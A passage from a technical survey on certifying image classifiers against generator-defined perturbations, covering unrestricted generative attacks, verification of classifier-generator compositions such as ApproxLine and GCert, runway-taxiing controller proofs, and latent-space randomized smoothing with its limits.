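Within a small norm ball, a perturbed image can be assumed to keep the original's label. A generated image has no original, so Song and colleagues asked five paid workers to label each one, with the option of answering that it showed no valid digit. The attack succeeded if the majority chose the intended class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time.

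They attacked two classifiers with certified training for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong. People agreed with the intended digit on 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The certificates guarantee that attacks inside the ball can flip at most 35.0% and 5.8% of the test images, respectively. The attack does not contradict these proofs, because its images are not close to any particular test image. Adversarial training did no better as a defence. On MNIST, the best published norm-bounded attack fooled a strong adversarially trained network on 10.4% of images, while 85.2% of the generated images fooled it and kept their intended label.

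A norm-bounded attack can match these rates if its radius is large enough, but the changes become obvious. With a radius of 0.31, such an attack fooled the first certified classifier 86.0% of the time. People shown one of its images beside a real digit picked out the altered one 92.9% of the time. They picked out the generated images 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so most of those images still looked artificial.

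This threat model has no radius and no test image to certify. A certificate would guarantee, for each class y, that the classifier returns y for every allowed code. But the generator sometimes produces images that don't match the intended class. People rejected the intended label on 11.2% of the images that fooled the second classifier, and on 42.7% of those for the digit 1. If such an image clearly shows another digit, a classifier certified on the whole set must misclassify it.

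Song and colleagues also added a small amount of optimised pixel noise to the generator's output, which gives the thin set some thickness. With noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, the success rate rose from 84.2% to 91.6% on photographs of house numbers but fell from 91.1% to 86.7% on faces.

### Diffusion models as generators

Diffusion models have since become the standard way to generate realistic images. Robustness research has mostly used them for defense, to remove noise before classification, while the perturbation set remains a norm ball. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests that they could also model the threat. Because their samples lie close to a target distribution, they might cover part of the set of distributions that a worst-case analysis allows, and so simulate the worst one. The overview presents this as an expectation and gives no method or experiment.

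A diffusion model with deterministic sampling fits the definition of S(x), with the starting noise as the code. The code has as many values as the image, so the set need not be thin. But attacks and proofs over this set take a lot of computation. If sampling takes 50 denoising steps, a 50-step latent attack needs 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes through the denoiser for each image. A proof by bound propagation would have to carry its bounds through all 50 denoising steps before reaching the classifier.

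## Verifying a classifier through the generator

The images that a generator g can produce form a curved set in pixel space, but the codes it takes as input form a simple set, such as a ball, a box or a line. To prove that a classifier f assigns the same class to all of these images, one can connect g to f and treat them as a single network, f∘g, which takes a code and returns a class. The classifier is constant on the set of images exactly when f∘g is constant on the set of allowed codes, and any verifier that supports the layers of both networks can check this. However, the verifier has to propagate its bounds through the whole generator before it reaches the classifier.

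### Why bounds loosen inside the generator

Interval bound propagation encloses the values in a new box after every layer. Suppose a code has two values, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generator layer rotates the pair by 45° and adds a constant that keeps all ReLU units active. The true set keeps its size and shape, so neither value is ever more than 0.141 from its centre. But each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, because it must enclose the last box after a 45° rotation. The half-width is 0.2 after two layers, 0.4 after four and 3.2 after ten.

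Verifiers that track linear relations between values follow these rotations exactly, but they have trouble when the set of generated images bends. For example, a generator could map a code z between −1 and 1 to two pixels, x₁ = ReLU(−z) and x₂ = ReLU(z). As z rises, the left pixel fades to black and then the right one brightens. The classifier's score is 0.4 − min(x₁, x₂), which is positive unless both pixels are at least 0.4. At least one pixel is black in every generated image, so the score is always 0.4.

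The images form a path from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex shape that contains both ends also contains their average, (0.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.1. A verifier that encloses the generated images in a convex shape therefore cannot certify this classifier, even if it handles the classifier's layers exactly. Splitting the range of codes at z = 0 solves this example, but a real generator bends in many more places.

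*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a head turning from one side to the other. The average of the two end images is a meaningless overlay of two faces, and every convex method has to include it in the set it analyzes.

### Following a line of codes

Mirman and colleagues restrict the codes to the line segment between two points. In their main example, the endpoints are the codes of a photograph of a head and its mirror image, and the codes in between decode to images of the head at intermediate angles. They call their verifier ApproxLine and published a later version, GenProve, in 2021.

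A linear layer maps a line segment to another segment, so the verifier only has to compute the new endpoints. A ReLU layer bends a segment wherever one of its units switches on or off, so the verifier cuts the segment at those points and each piece stays straight. Repeating this for every layer gives the exact output of f∘g as a chain of segments. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced this method in 2019 as ExactLine.

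The chain can become very long. A layer that folds an interval in half and stretches it back to full length doubles the number of segments, so ten such layers produce 1,024 segments and twenty produce over a million. Mirman and colleagues note that better generators tend to produce more segments.

ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes. In a worked example of this step, the generator's output is a chain of four segments through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The segments represent 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the line of codes.

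1. The ReLU layer sets negative values to zero. The first and third segments cross zero halfway along, so the verifier cuts them in half and now has six segments.
2. The first five segments are short and close together. The verifier encloses them in one box with corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), which represents 60% of the codes.
3. The next layer maps the box by interval arithmetic and the remaining segment by its ends.
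4. At the output, the correct class wins everywhere in the box but not everywhere on the segment.

The verifier has proved that the classifier is right on at least 60% of the codes. The codes for each point of the remaining segment are known exactly, so the verifier can also cut that segment at the decision boundary. If the classifier is right on three quarters of the segment, it is right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90% of the codes. A box that straddles the boundary would count towards the upper bound on this share but not the lower bound, because the position of the codes within the box is unknown.

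If the whole output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, every image on the line has an ordinary certificate. Otherwise, the method gives lower and upper bounds on the share of codes whose images are classified correctly. Mirman and colleagues call these bounds probabilistic because they describe a randomly drawn code, but the bounds hold with certainty, unlike those from randomized smoothing.

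ApproxLine was tested on 64×64-pixel CelebA photographs. The generators were decoders with 32 or 64 latent dimensions and 74,128 neurons, and the classifier was a detector for 40 facial attributes with 24,676 neurons. For each of 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the share of the line between their latent codes on which the detected attributes stayed the same. Its upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds.

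ApproxLine did much better than the alternatives. A convex method was faster but proved nothing. Exact tracking often ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card, and random sampling often reached the 60-second time limit. Sampling is slow because it takes about 3.8 million decoded images to get an interval of width 0.002 around a share near one half with 99.99% confidence. On MNIST, exact tracking fitted in memory but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine, and two convex methods more precise than the first still proved nothing.

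For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues compared four generators. In the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the entire line. In another test, they added a moustache to a face by moving its code in the direction that separates faces with moustaches from those without. They proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same. The detector's answer for "no beard" changed along the line, and the fraction of the line where it was correct was between 83.522% and 83.528%.

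These numbers are precise, but they describe only one line through the latent space. The method also tests the two networks together, so if the detected attribute changes partway along the line, the detector may have made a mistake or the generator may have produced a different face.

### Making one direction mean one change

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that a line between two codes may not contain the images one wants to certify. Testing a classifier on a dog's movement from lying to standing requires photographs of the same dog in both positions. The line between the codes of two faces at different angles may also change the gender, and the line between the codes of a digit and the same digit rotated by 30° may pass through a rotation of 90°.

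Their system, GCert, changes the latent space so that each direction corresponds to one kind of change. It requires two properties:

- **Continuity.** A small step in the code makes a small change in the image's content, and intermediate codes give intermediate images.
- **Independence.** Moving along one direction does not alter anything else.

Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an extra loss to get continuity. At each step they draw two random codes and a point between them, and the loss pulls the image at that point towards the corresponding point on the straight line between the two end images. If this loss reached zero, the intermediate images would be cross-fades, like the overlaid faces in Mirman's example. They also keep the original training loss, which discourages cross-fades because they do not look like real photographs.

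To get independent directions, the method computes the matrix J of derivatives of the image's pixels with respect to the code, then separates JᵀJ into a low-rank part and a remainder treated as noise. The low-rank part yields perpendicular directions that change the image, and the other directions leave it almost unchanged. For large face photographs, the method found about 35 directions of the first kind. To alter only the eyes, it takes a direction that changes the eye region and keeps only the component that leaves the rest of the image alone.

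For weather, Yuan and colleagues train one generator for rain and one for fog, each with an extra input that sets the strength of the effect, and certify the classifier over a range of that input.

In each case, the altered images correspond to a segment of codes, which any verifier can then propagate through f∘g. Yuan and colleagues call the segment sound if it generates every altered image and complete if it generates no others. They prove that the combined certification is sound if and only if both the verifier and the segment are sound, and complete if and only if both are complete.

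The lemma is useful because it separates two sources of error, but the hard part is then showing that the segment is sound and complete. Yuan and colleagues argue that this follows from continuity and independence, but a training loss encourages continuity without guaranteeing it, and Khan and colleagues found that their trained networks broke a similar constraint. The derivatives in J also describe only very small steps from one code, so a direction that changes only the eyes at first may change something else further along.

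The empirical checks are encouraging but limited. For rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing, Yuan and colleagues measured the smallest rectangle around the generated digit at intermediate codes, and all 10,000 measurements lay within the expected range. They had no ground truth for checking changes in facial features or style.

Exact tracking also requires a piecewise-linear generator. Image generators usually end in a smooth function, such as a sigmoid, that keeps pixel values in range. Yuan and colleagues replace it with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which keeps values between 0 and 1. They estimate that tracking a line segment instead of a region reduces the worst-case work from (2ᴺ)ᴸ to (N²)ᴸ for L layers of N neurons. This is polynomial in the width but still exponential in the depth.

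The table shows complete certification results on MNIST with ExactLine as the verifier. Each entry is the average, over 100 test digits, of the largest change within which the classifier provably kept its answer.

| Classifier | Rotation | Shift in pixels | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional layers, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 | 39% | 1.76 s |
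| 4 convolutional layers, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 | 44% | 3.86 s |
| Same network, trained on altered digits | 90.0° | 9.3 | 51% | 3.85 s |

Yuan and colleagues also compared their set with that of DeepG, which bounds rotations and shifts using their formulas. For rotations of up to 30°, the average gap between a pixel's lowest and highest values was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert. DeepG's bounds are guaranteed to contain every true rotation, whereas GCert's are guaranteed to contain every image on the generator's segment, so part of the difference could come from rotations that the generator does not reproduce exactly.

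One study examined a network that decides whether two CelebA photographs show the same person, and bounded the share of altered images on which its answer stayed the same. Turning the head had little effect, with bounds of 97.6% and 100%. Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses, had the largest effect, with bounds of 60.3% and 69.7%.

The largest images they certified were driving scenes of 256×128 pixels, for which they used a faster, incomplete verifier. At low strength, the network provably kept its steering decision on 97.5% of 500 images in rain and 96.2% in fog. At high strength, the shares were 70.9% and 61.7%. Because the verifier is incomplete, some of the remaining images may also be safe.

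### Balls of codes and smooth output layers

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, certify a whole ball of codes instead of a line. They train generators by the method of Wong and Kolter, so they measure the ball's radius δ in units of σ(x), the prior network's standard deviations. Each code has eight values. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they keep the sigmoid output layer, which has 784 units for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

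Verifiers usually enclose a sigmoid between two straight lines. Suppose a sigmoid outputs the brightness of one pixel, and its input lies between −4 and 4. A line that starts on the curve at −4 and touches it again higher up is a valid upper bound. At an input of −2, the sigmoid's value is 0.12, but the line allows values up to 0.31. The verifier may then find a "counterexample" in which the pixel has a brightness of 0.30 at that input, which the generator cannot produce. Older verifiers then stop without an answer.

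Wu and colleagues instead use the false counterexample to improve the bounds:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks, to prove that the class stays the same. If it succeeds, the proof also holds for the real network, because the enclosure contains all of the network's true values.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample, compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true sigmoid value. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
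4. Otherwise, add a tighter bound to sigmoids whose values do not match. In the example above, the new bound consists of two line segments that meet on the curve at (−2, 0.12), so it excludes the value 0.30.
5. Return to step 2.

The first round adds at most 30 new bounds, and the limit doubles with each round. Every added bend gives the verifier more cases to check, so it helps to refine only where a counterexample requires it. When Wu and colleagues refined all sigmoids from the start, the certified radius was smaller in every MNIST test, for example 0.137 instead of 0.157.

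The gain over a verifier without refinement was moderate. With the smallest MNIST classifier and generator, the average certified radius under shearing rose from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. Under fog on CIFAR-10, the radius rose from 0.273 to 0.287 for one pair of networks. Simple bound propagation without search gave radii of 0.104 and 0.219 in these two tests.

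The next table shows how many of the first 100 correctly classified test images Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes per image. The classifiers had ordinary training.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Average time at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 | 14 s |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 | 51 s |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 | 37 s |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 | 123 s |
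| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 | 178 s |
| MNIST, shearing | 76 | 4 | 0 | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 | 19 s |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 | 40 s |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 | 256 s |

Rates for different changes are not directly comparable, because each change has its own generator and δ is relative to that generator's σ(x). The radii are also small. If the code follows a standard normal distribution, only about one in 2,000 random codes has all eight values between −0.5 and 0.5, so a certificate at δ = 0.5 covers a small part of what the generator can produce.

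Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy on generated images can be a poor guide to certified robustness. Two MNIST networks trained by different methods had similar accuracy on sheared digits from the generator (78.7% and 79.5%), but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of correctly classified images for the first and 73.8% for the second. A third network, trained on the generator's images, reached 96.5% accuracy and a certified rate of 86.6%. These certified rates are for targeted robustness, which normally means ruling out one particular wrong class rather than all nine.

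When the verifier finds a real counterexample, a person can look at the image it represents. The classifier needs more training if the image is a plausible sheared digit, and the generator needs more training if the image is not recognisable.

### From one image to a moving aircraft

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) applies the same construction to a property of a sequence of decisions. A network steers a small aircraft as it taxis down a runway at 5 m/s, using images from a camera on the wing. The goal is to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre.

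The controller estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, from an 8×16-pixel greyscale image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Nobody can write down the set of images that look like a runway, so Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator takes p, θ and two latent values, which stand for variation such as the visibility of the centreline's dashes. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128.

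Most verifiers require simple ReLU networks, so the team first trained a convolutional generator and then a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. When they trained the smaller network directly as a GAN, it showed signs of mode collapse, in which a generator's outputs vary too little.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions in the cell and all latent values.
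3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Mark a cell as unsafe if it lies off the runway or if the aircraft could move from it to an unsafe cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. For a marked cell, the result is inconclusive because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go. Katz and colleagues report guarantees that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. The latent values may differ at each step, so the guarantee covers any sequence of runway appearances the generator can produce.

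The calculation overestimates the reachable positions for two reasons, both of which Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) try to fix in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. First, it doesn't track how steering depends on position within a cell. Suppose the heading error in a cell lies between 0° and 2°, and the controller always corrects half of it. The new error is then between 0° and 1°. But a calculation using only the range of the correction, 0° to 1°, has to allow any new error between −1° and 2°, a range three times as wide. Second, it rounds the reachable area up to whole cells at every step, so the excess accumulates.

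To fix the first problem, Cai and colleagues add the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the verifier bounds the next position directly. This can fail if the equations contain a tangent and the verifier's loose bounds on the angle go beyond 90°, so the tangent has no finite bound. For small ReLU networks, they instead compute the exact set of outputs and how it depends on the inputs, then bound the error of a linear approximation to the motion.

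To reduce the rounding, they chain several time steps into one long network and round only at the end. Each step adds a copy of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion, so current verifiers cannot handle arbitrarily long chains.

On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the newer method's. The evaluation also covered an emergency braking system whose generator produces 24 times as many image values and whose controllers include convolutional and transformer layers. There, the earlier method could not prove any starting state safe, while the newer method could verify some sets of states.

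### How far these proofs scale

The size of the networks that can be verified depends strongly on the dimension of the code set. Mirman and colleagues handled nearly 100,000 neurons when the codes lay on a single line. Wu and colleagues used eight code values and MNIST classifiers with at most 128 and 64 units in their two hidden layers, and they say the classifiers they can verify are smaller than common architectures such as ResNet. Dividing the codes into cells helps only in low dimensions, because with ten intervals per value, four values give 10,000 cells and eight give 100 million. Katz and colleagues divide only the position and heading, and treat the latent values as a single block.

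Certifying a classifier along separate lines does not certify it over a whole region. A face classifier that is safe along each of 35 directions may still fail when the eyes close and the head turns at the same time.

Image size is another constraint. Yuan and colleagues trained generators on 256×256-pixel face images but did not certify classifiers on them, because current verifiers cannot handle images that large.

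All the generators in these studies are autoencoders or GANs, which produce an image in one pass. None of the five teams tested a diffusion model, although Yuan and colleagues' retraining method does not depend on the type of generator. A diffusion model applies the same network many times, so errors in the bounds can build up at each step, as in the aircraft's control loop. A ball of codes would also have 12,288 dimensions for a 64×64 colour image, compared with eight in Wu and colleagues' study. A line of codes would still have one dimension, but the number of segments could grow with every denoising step.

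## Random noise in the latent space

A verifier has to bound every layer of the generator and the classifier, which limits it to small networks and short codes. Randomized smoothing only has to run the two networks many times, so it works with any size and architecture. Wong and Kolter applied it to their learned perturbation sets by adding noise to the latent code instead of the pixels. However, their certificate does not cover the images a deployed classifier would receive.

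### Voting over random codes

The algorithm in the appendix of Wong and Kolter is ordinary smoothing, except that each noisy code passes through the generator g before the classifier f. For an image x, it draws 100 codes z from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and takes the class f predicts most often for the images g(z, x) as its guess. It then draws 10,000 new codes, because the votes that selected the class would overstate its share, and uses them to compute a lower bound p on the probability of that class at 99.9% confidence. The latent radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), on the same scale as the latent balls in the earlier attacks on these sets.

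Certifying one image takes 10,100 runs each of the generator and the classifier, whereas a 50-step latent attack needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. With a diffusion model that takes 50 denoising steps, certification would need about half a million runs of the denoiser.

### Certified corruptions and lighting

On CIFAR-10, the test radii were 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the same as in the latent attacks. With 10,000 samples, a unanimous vote gives the largest possible radius, 3.2σ, so Wong and Kolter chose one σ for each test radius to make this maximum equal to it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

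| σ | Clean | Corrupted | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

The 86.7% in the last row may be an error. It equals the clean accuracy, which would mean that every correctly classified image had a radius of at least 2.7, although fewer than half reached 3.9.

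Certificates at a radius of 3.9 cover most defocus blur and JPEG compression. No image was certified at a radius of 10.2, which would have required all 10,000 votes to agree. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise vectors are too long, and put their typical length at 23. That figure is for σ = 1 in a latent code of about 500 values. At σ = 3.19 the typical length is about 71, far beyond the full radius of 28, so the generator has to decode codes unlike any it saw in training.

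The lighting experiment used σ = 6.90 and a maximum radius of 17, which matches a vote of 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. Under real lighting changes, the smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 41.7% for latent adversarial training. The smoothed model certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius of 7.35, and a ball of that radius contains half of the real lighting changes.

### The received image is already perturbed

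Suppose an adversary picks a code u and submits x̃ = g(u, x). The smoothing theorem compares the vote over g(z, x) with the vote over g(u + z, x). The centre of the noise shifts, but the generator's input is the clean image x in both votes. A deployed classifier receives only x̃, so it would vote over g(z, x̃) = g(z, g(u, x)) instead.

The two votes agree if g(z, g(u, x)) = g(u + z, x). Flows between pixels satisfy this additivity condition, but a generator's training does not ensure it.

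For example, suppose a generator adds fog by multiplying an image's contrast by 0.6 + 0.1z, the classifier is right whenever the contrast exceeds 0.4, and σ is 1. The clean image has contrast 1, so its noisy copies have contrast 0.6 + 0.1z, which exceeds 0.4 when z > −2. This happens with probability 97.7%, so the certified radius is 2.

The adversary picks u = −1, well inside this radius, and submits an image with contrast 0.5.

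| Vote | Contrast of the noisy copies | Share of correct votes |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the certificate, g(−1 + z, x) | 0.5 + 0.1z | 84.1% |
| Taken by the deployed classifier, g(z, x̃) | 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.1z) = 0.3 + 0.05z | 2.3% |

The deployed classifier adds fog to an image that is already foggy, and misclassifies it. The base classifier would have classified it correctly, because 0.5 is above 0.4. A generator that multiplied the contrast by 2ᶻ would avoid this problem, since 2ᶻ·2ᵘ = 2ᶻ⁺ᵘ.

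The example resembles the corruption experiment, in which Wong and Kolter trained the generator to turn unaltered photographs into corrupted ones. A corrupted photograph is unlike the generator's training inputs, and the generator would corrupt it again. Wong and Kolter describe their models as certifiably robust to adversarial corruptions and lighting changes but do not discuss running the generator on an altered image.

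The certificate holds for latent codes near the clean image. It is useful in testing, where the evaluator has x, for measuring how much latent change the vote tolerates. It does not guarantee the smoothed classifier's predictions on received images. It also does not cover the base classifier f, because the majority around u can be right while f misclassifies g(u, x) itself. Exact verification of f∘g does prove that f is right on every such image, and the deployed system then does not need the generator.

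### Encoding the received image

One solution is to recover the latent code of the received image and add the noise to that code. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) does this to certify that a classifier treats similar people alike. For example, a smile detector should give the same answer for two faces that differ only in skin tone.

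Their generator is Glow, a normalizing flow (an invertible network). Its encoder E turns any image into a code with as many values as the image, and its decoder D recovers the image exactly from that code. They compute a skin-tone direction a by subtracting the average code of faces without the label "pale skin" from the average code of faces with it. The perturbation set of an image x contains every image D(E(x) + t·a) with |t| ≤ ε.

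If an adversary submits such an image, the encoder returns E(x) + t·a. Adding noise s·a then gives E(x) + (t + s)·a, so the noise and the adversary's change add up exactly. This assumes exact arithmetic, but saving the image in an ordinary file rounds its pixel values, which can move the code slightly off the line.

The certificate covers the encoder, a second network R that turns the code into 512 features, and the classifier:

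1. Encode the received image.
2. Apply center smoothing to R with noise along a. This gives a centre r and a distance d such that the smoothed features of every image in the set lie within d of r.
3. Smooth the classifier with Gaussian noise on the features, which gives a certified radius around r.
4. If this radius is larger than d, every image in the set receives the same class.

Each of the two smoothing steps can fail with a small probability, and the probability that the whole certificate fails is at most the sum of the two. Training also helps by penalising R for mapping images on the same line to features that are far apart. The generator runs only once per image, because the noisy copies pass only through R and the classifier. Certifying one image takes up to 6 seconds.

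Peychev and colleagues tested smile detectors on 312 CelebA test photographs of 64×64 pixels. They could certify a detector with ordinary training against changes in skin tone on 0.6% of faces. Adding random images from each line to the training data raised this share to 12.2%, and their own method reached 98.0%. Accuracy was between 85.7% and 86.3% in all three cases. For joint changes in skin tone, age and blond hair, the shares were 0.0%, 3.6% and 86.5%. These shares are not certified accuracies, because they include faces that the detector consistently misclassifies.

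The results depend on how one chooses the direction. An average difference between two groups of faces can include other traits that are more common in one group. When Peychev and colleagues instead took the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary, adding random images certified 90.3% of faces for skin tone, and their method certified 98.8%. They acknowledge that the set can omit images that people would consider similar, so a certificate for the generator's faces may not hold for real ones.

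The method requires an invertible generator. A variational autoencoder such as the one Wong and Kolter trained does not reproduce its input exactly, and an ordinary GAN has no encoder.

### Covering the mismatch with a second noise

In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) keep the noise on the received image and measure how far the transformation is from additive. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Image translation and Gaussian blur are resolvable, but zoom blur and pixelation are not.

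For a transformation with parameter θ, such as the strength of a blur, they train a surrogate network of the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H decodes the sum of the two encodings into the altered image. The smoothed classifier runs this surrogate on the received image, adding noise with standard deviation σ₁ to θ and noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the sum.

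Let the adversary submit x̃ = τ(ξ, x), and let F₁ be linear with matrix A. A small change in ξ moves the encoding F₂(x̃) at some rate J, while the same change in θ moves the sum by A. If J = A, the adversary's change looks exactly like a shift in the noise on θ, and the ordinary proof applies. Otherwise the second noise has to hide the difference. The radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/(2M), where M = max √(1/σ₁² + ‖J − A‖²/σ₂²).

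Here p and q are the probabilities of the top two classes, and the maximum is over all parameters ξ the adversary may use. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, a perfect match gives M = 2. A mismatch of 0.2 gives M = 2.83, which cuts the radius by 29%, and a mismatch of 1 gives M = 10.2, which cuts it by 80%.

The certificate is sound only if the value used for M is at least the true maximum. It also covers the surrogate instead of the real blur. Hao and colleagues prove that an approximation error of at most e multiplies the radius by no less than 1 − Ke, where K depends on the surrogate's layers but not on the classifier. The error bound must hold for every allowed parameter, which a low average error on test images does not ensure.

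The table shows results on CIFAR-10 in percent. The attacks search for the worst parameter.

| Transformation | Ordinary network under attack | Smoothed classifier under attack | Smoothed classifier, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | 65.4 | 68.4 | 65.6 |
| Rotational blur | 33.1 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| Defocus blur | 16.6 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Pixelation | 38.2 | 49.2 | 45.3 |

None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify the last three transformations or zoom blur, for which the certified accuracy was 44.6%. For rotation, an earlier smoothing method with a rotation-specific bound did better, at 70.6%. The certified accuracies are at most 5.3 points below the accuracies under attack, so the proofs underestimate robust accuracy only slightly. Certified accuracy is low for blur mostly because the smoothed classifiers actually fail on many images.

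The method needs a transformation with a known parameter, so that software can generate training examples at every strength. A collection of snowy photographs has no such parameter. In principle, one could build a learned generator in the form H(F₁(z) + F₂(x)) from the start, and the theorem would apply without approximation error. But J would have to stay close to A in every direction of the code, and Wong and Kolter's codes have hundreds of dimensions.

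### Latent radii and concept flips

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses latent smoothing to test whether concept-bottleneck classifiers are more robust than a standard ResNet-50. A concept-bottleneck classifier first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then chooses a class from these concepts alone.

All test images come from generators, a StyleGAN for 200 bird species and a BigGAN for ten everyday classes. The study keeps only images on which both classifiers agree and treats their shared answer as correct. For each image, it samples 1,000 noisy copies of the latent code and certifies robustness at 95% confidence. The table shows the bird results.

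| σ | Vote correct, standard | Vote correct, concepts | Average radius, standard | Average radius, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.126 | 0.118 |

The averages include only images with a correct vote, so the larger radii at high noise apply to fewer images. The concept bottleneck gave no advantage here. On the ten everyday classes, both classifiers had a radius of about 2.46σ at every noise level, so the votes were almost always unanimous and the number of samples set the radius.

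To show what latent distances mean in images, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of 15 bird concepts changed. At a perturbation size of 0.1, an average of 0.79 concepts changed, and the standard classifier changed its answer on 42.2% of images. They define this size as the total length of the change, but it appears to be the noise per code value, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value changed the answer at almost the same rate, 39.2%, in a separate test. If so, the total length of the noise would be about 2.3, since StyleGAN codes usually have 512 values. The average certified radius of 0.103 would be more than twenty times smaller than a change that alters about one concept, and a change within that radius would probably be invisible.

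The study also smooths over concepts. Its generators contain an added layer that represents each image as a list of concepts, which an experimenter can switch on or off before generating the image. The smoothed classifier flips each concept with probability ρ and takes a vote, and the certificate gives the number of concepts an adversary can flip without changing the result. Additivity holds here because flipping the same concept twice restores it.

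For the everyday classes, the average certified radius at ρ = 0.2 was about three flips out of 18 concepts. For the birds it was below 0.01 flips, so almost no image had a certificate against even one flip. This is not necessarily a fault in the classifiers, because changing the colour of a bird's breast can make the bird a different species, which changes the correct label.

These certificates also require a known latent code. StyleGAN has no exact encoder, so a classifier given a photograph cannot find the code to which it should add the noise. Zhang and colleagues use smoothing mainly to compare models. They limit their conclusions to generated images and note that results may differ for real photographs.

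## What the generator leaves out: range and coverage

Exact verification can prove that a classifier is right on every image a generator produces from the allowed codes. These images make up the generator's range. The value of the proof for real photographs depends on coverage, meaning how much of the real variation lies in or near that range.

### A thin surface in pixel space

The decoder that Wong and Kolter trained on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs turns a code of 500 values into an image of 3,072 values. The images it makes from one photograph form a surface of at most 500 dimensions, which has zero volume in pixel space. Sensor noise slightly changes every colour value in a real photograph, so the photograph almost certainly does not lie exactly on this surface.

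Suppose a generator reproduces the noise-free version of a photograph exactly, and the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. Changing the latent code can match the part of the noise that runs along the surface of images the generator can produce, but not the part in the other 2,572 directions. If that surface is nearly flat at this scale, the photograph is still about 0.01 × √2572 ≈ 0.5 from it in ℓ2 distance.

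A classifier can fail just outside the generator's range. The two-pixel generator from earlier changes the brightness of (0.2, 0.6), and its range is a line segment on which the second pixel is three times the first. Let a classifier's score be 0.05 − |x₂ − 3x₁|, where a positive score is correct. The score is 0.05 on the whole segment, so a verifier certifies the classifier. At (0.2, 0.66), which is 0.019 from the segment, the score is −0.01 and the classifier is wrong.

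### Two properties of a good set

Wong and Kolter defined two properties that a learned perturbation set should have. Let x be an image and x̃ a real altered version of it.

- **Necessary subset.** The set contains an image close to x̃. Formally, the set S(x) has this property with approximation error δ if some x′ in S(x) satisfies d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d is a distance such as the mean squared error.
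- **Sufficient likelihood.** Random codes tend to produce images like x̃. The decoder's output g(z, x) is treated as the centre of a normal distribution over images, and the density of this distribution at x̃, averaged over random codes z from the allowed ball, must be at least δ.

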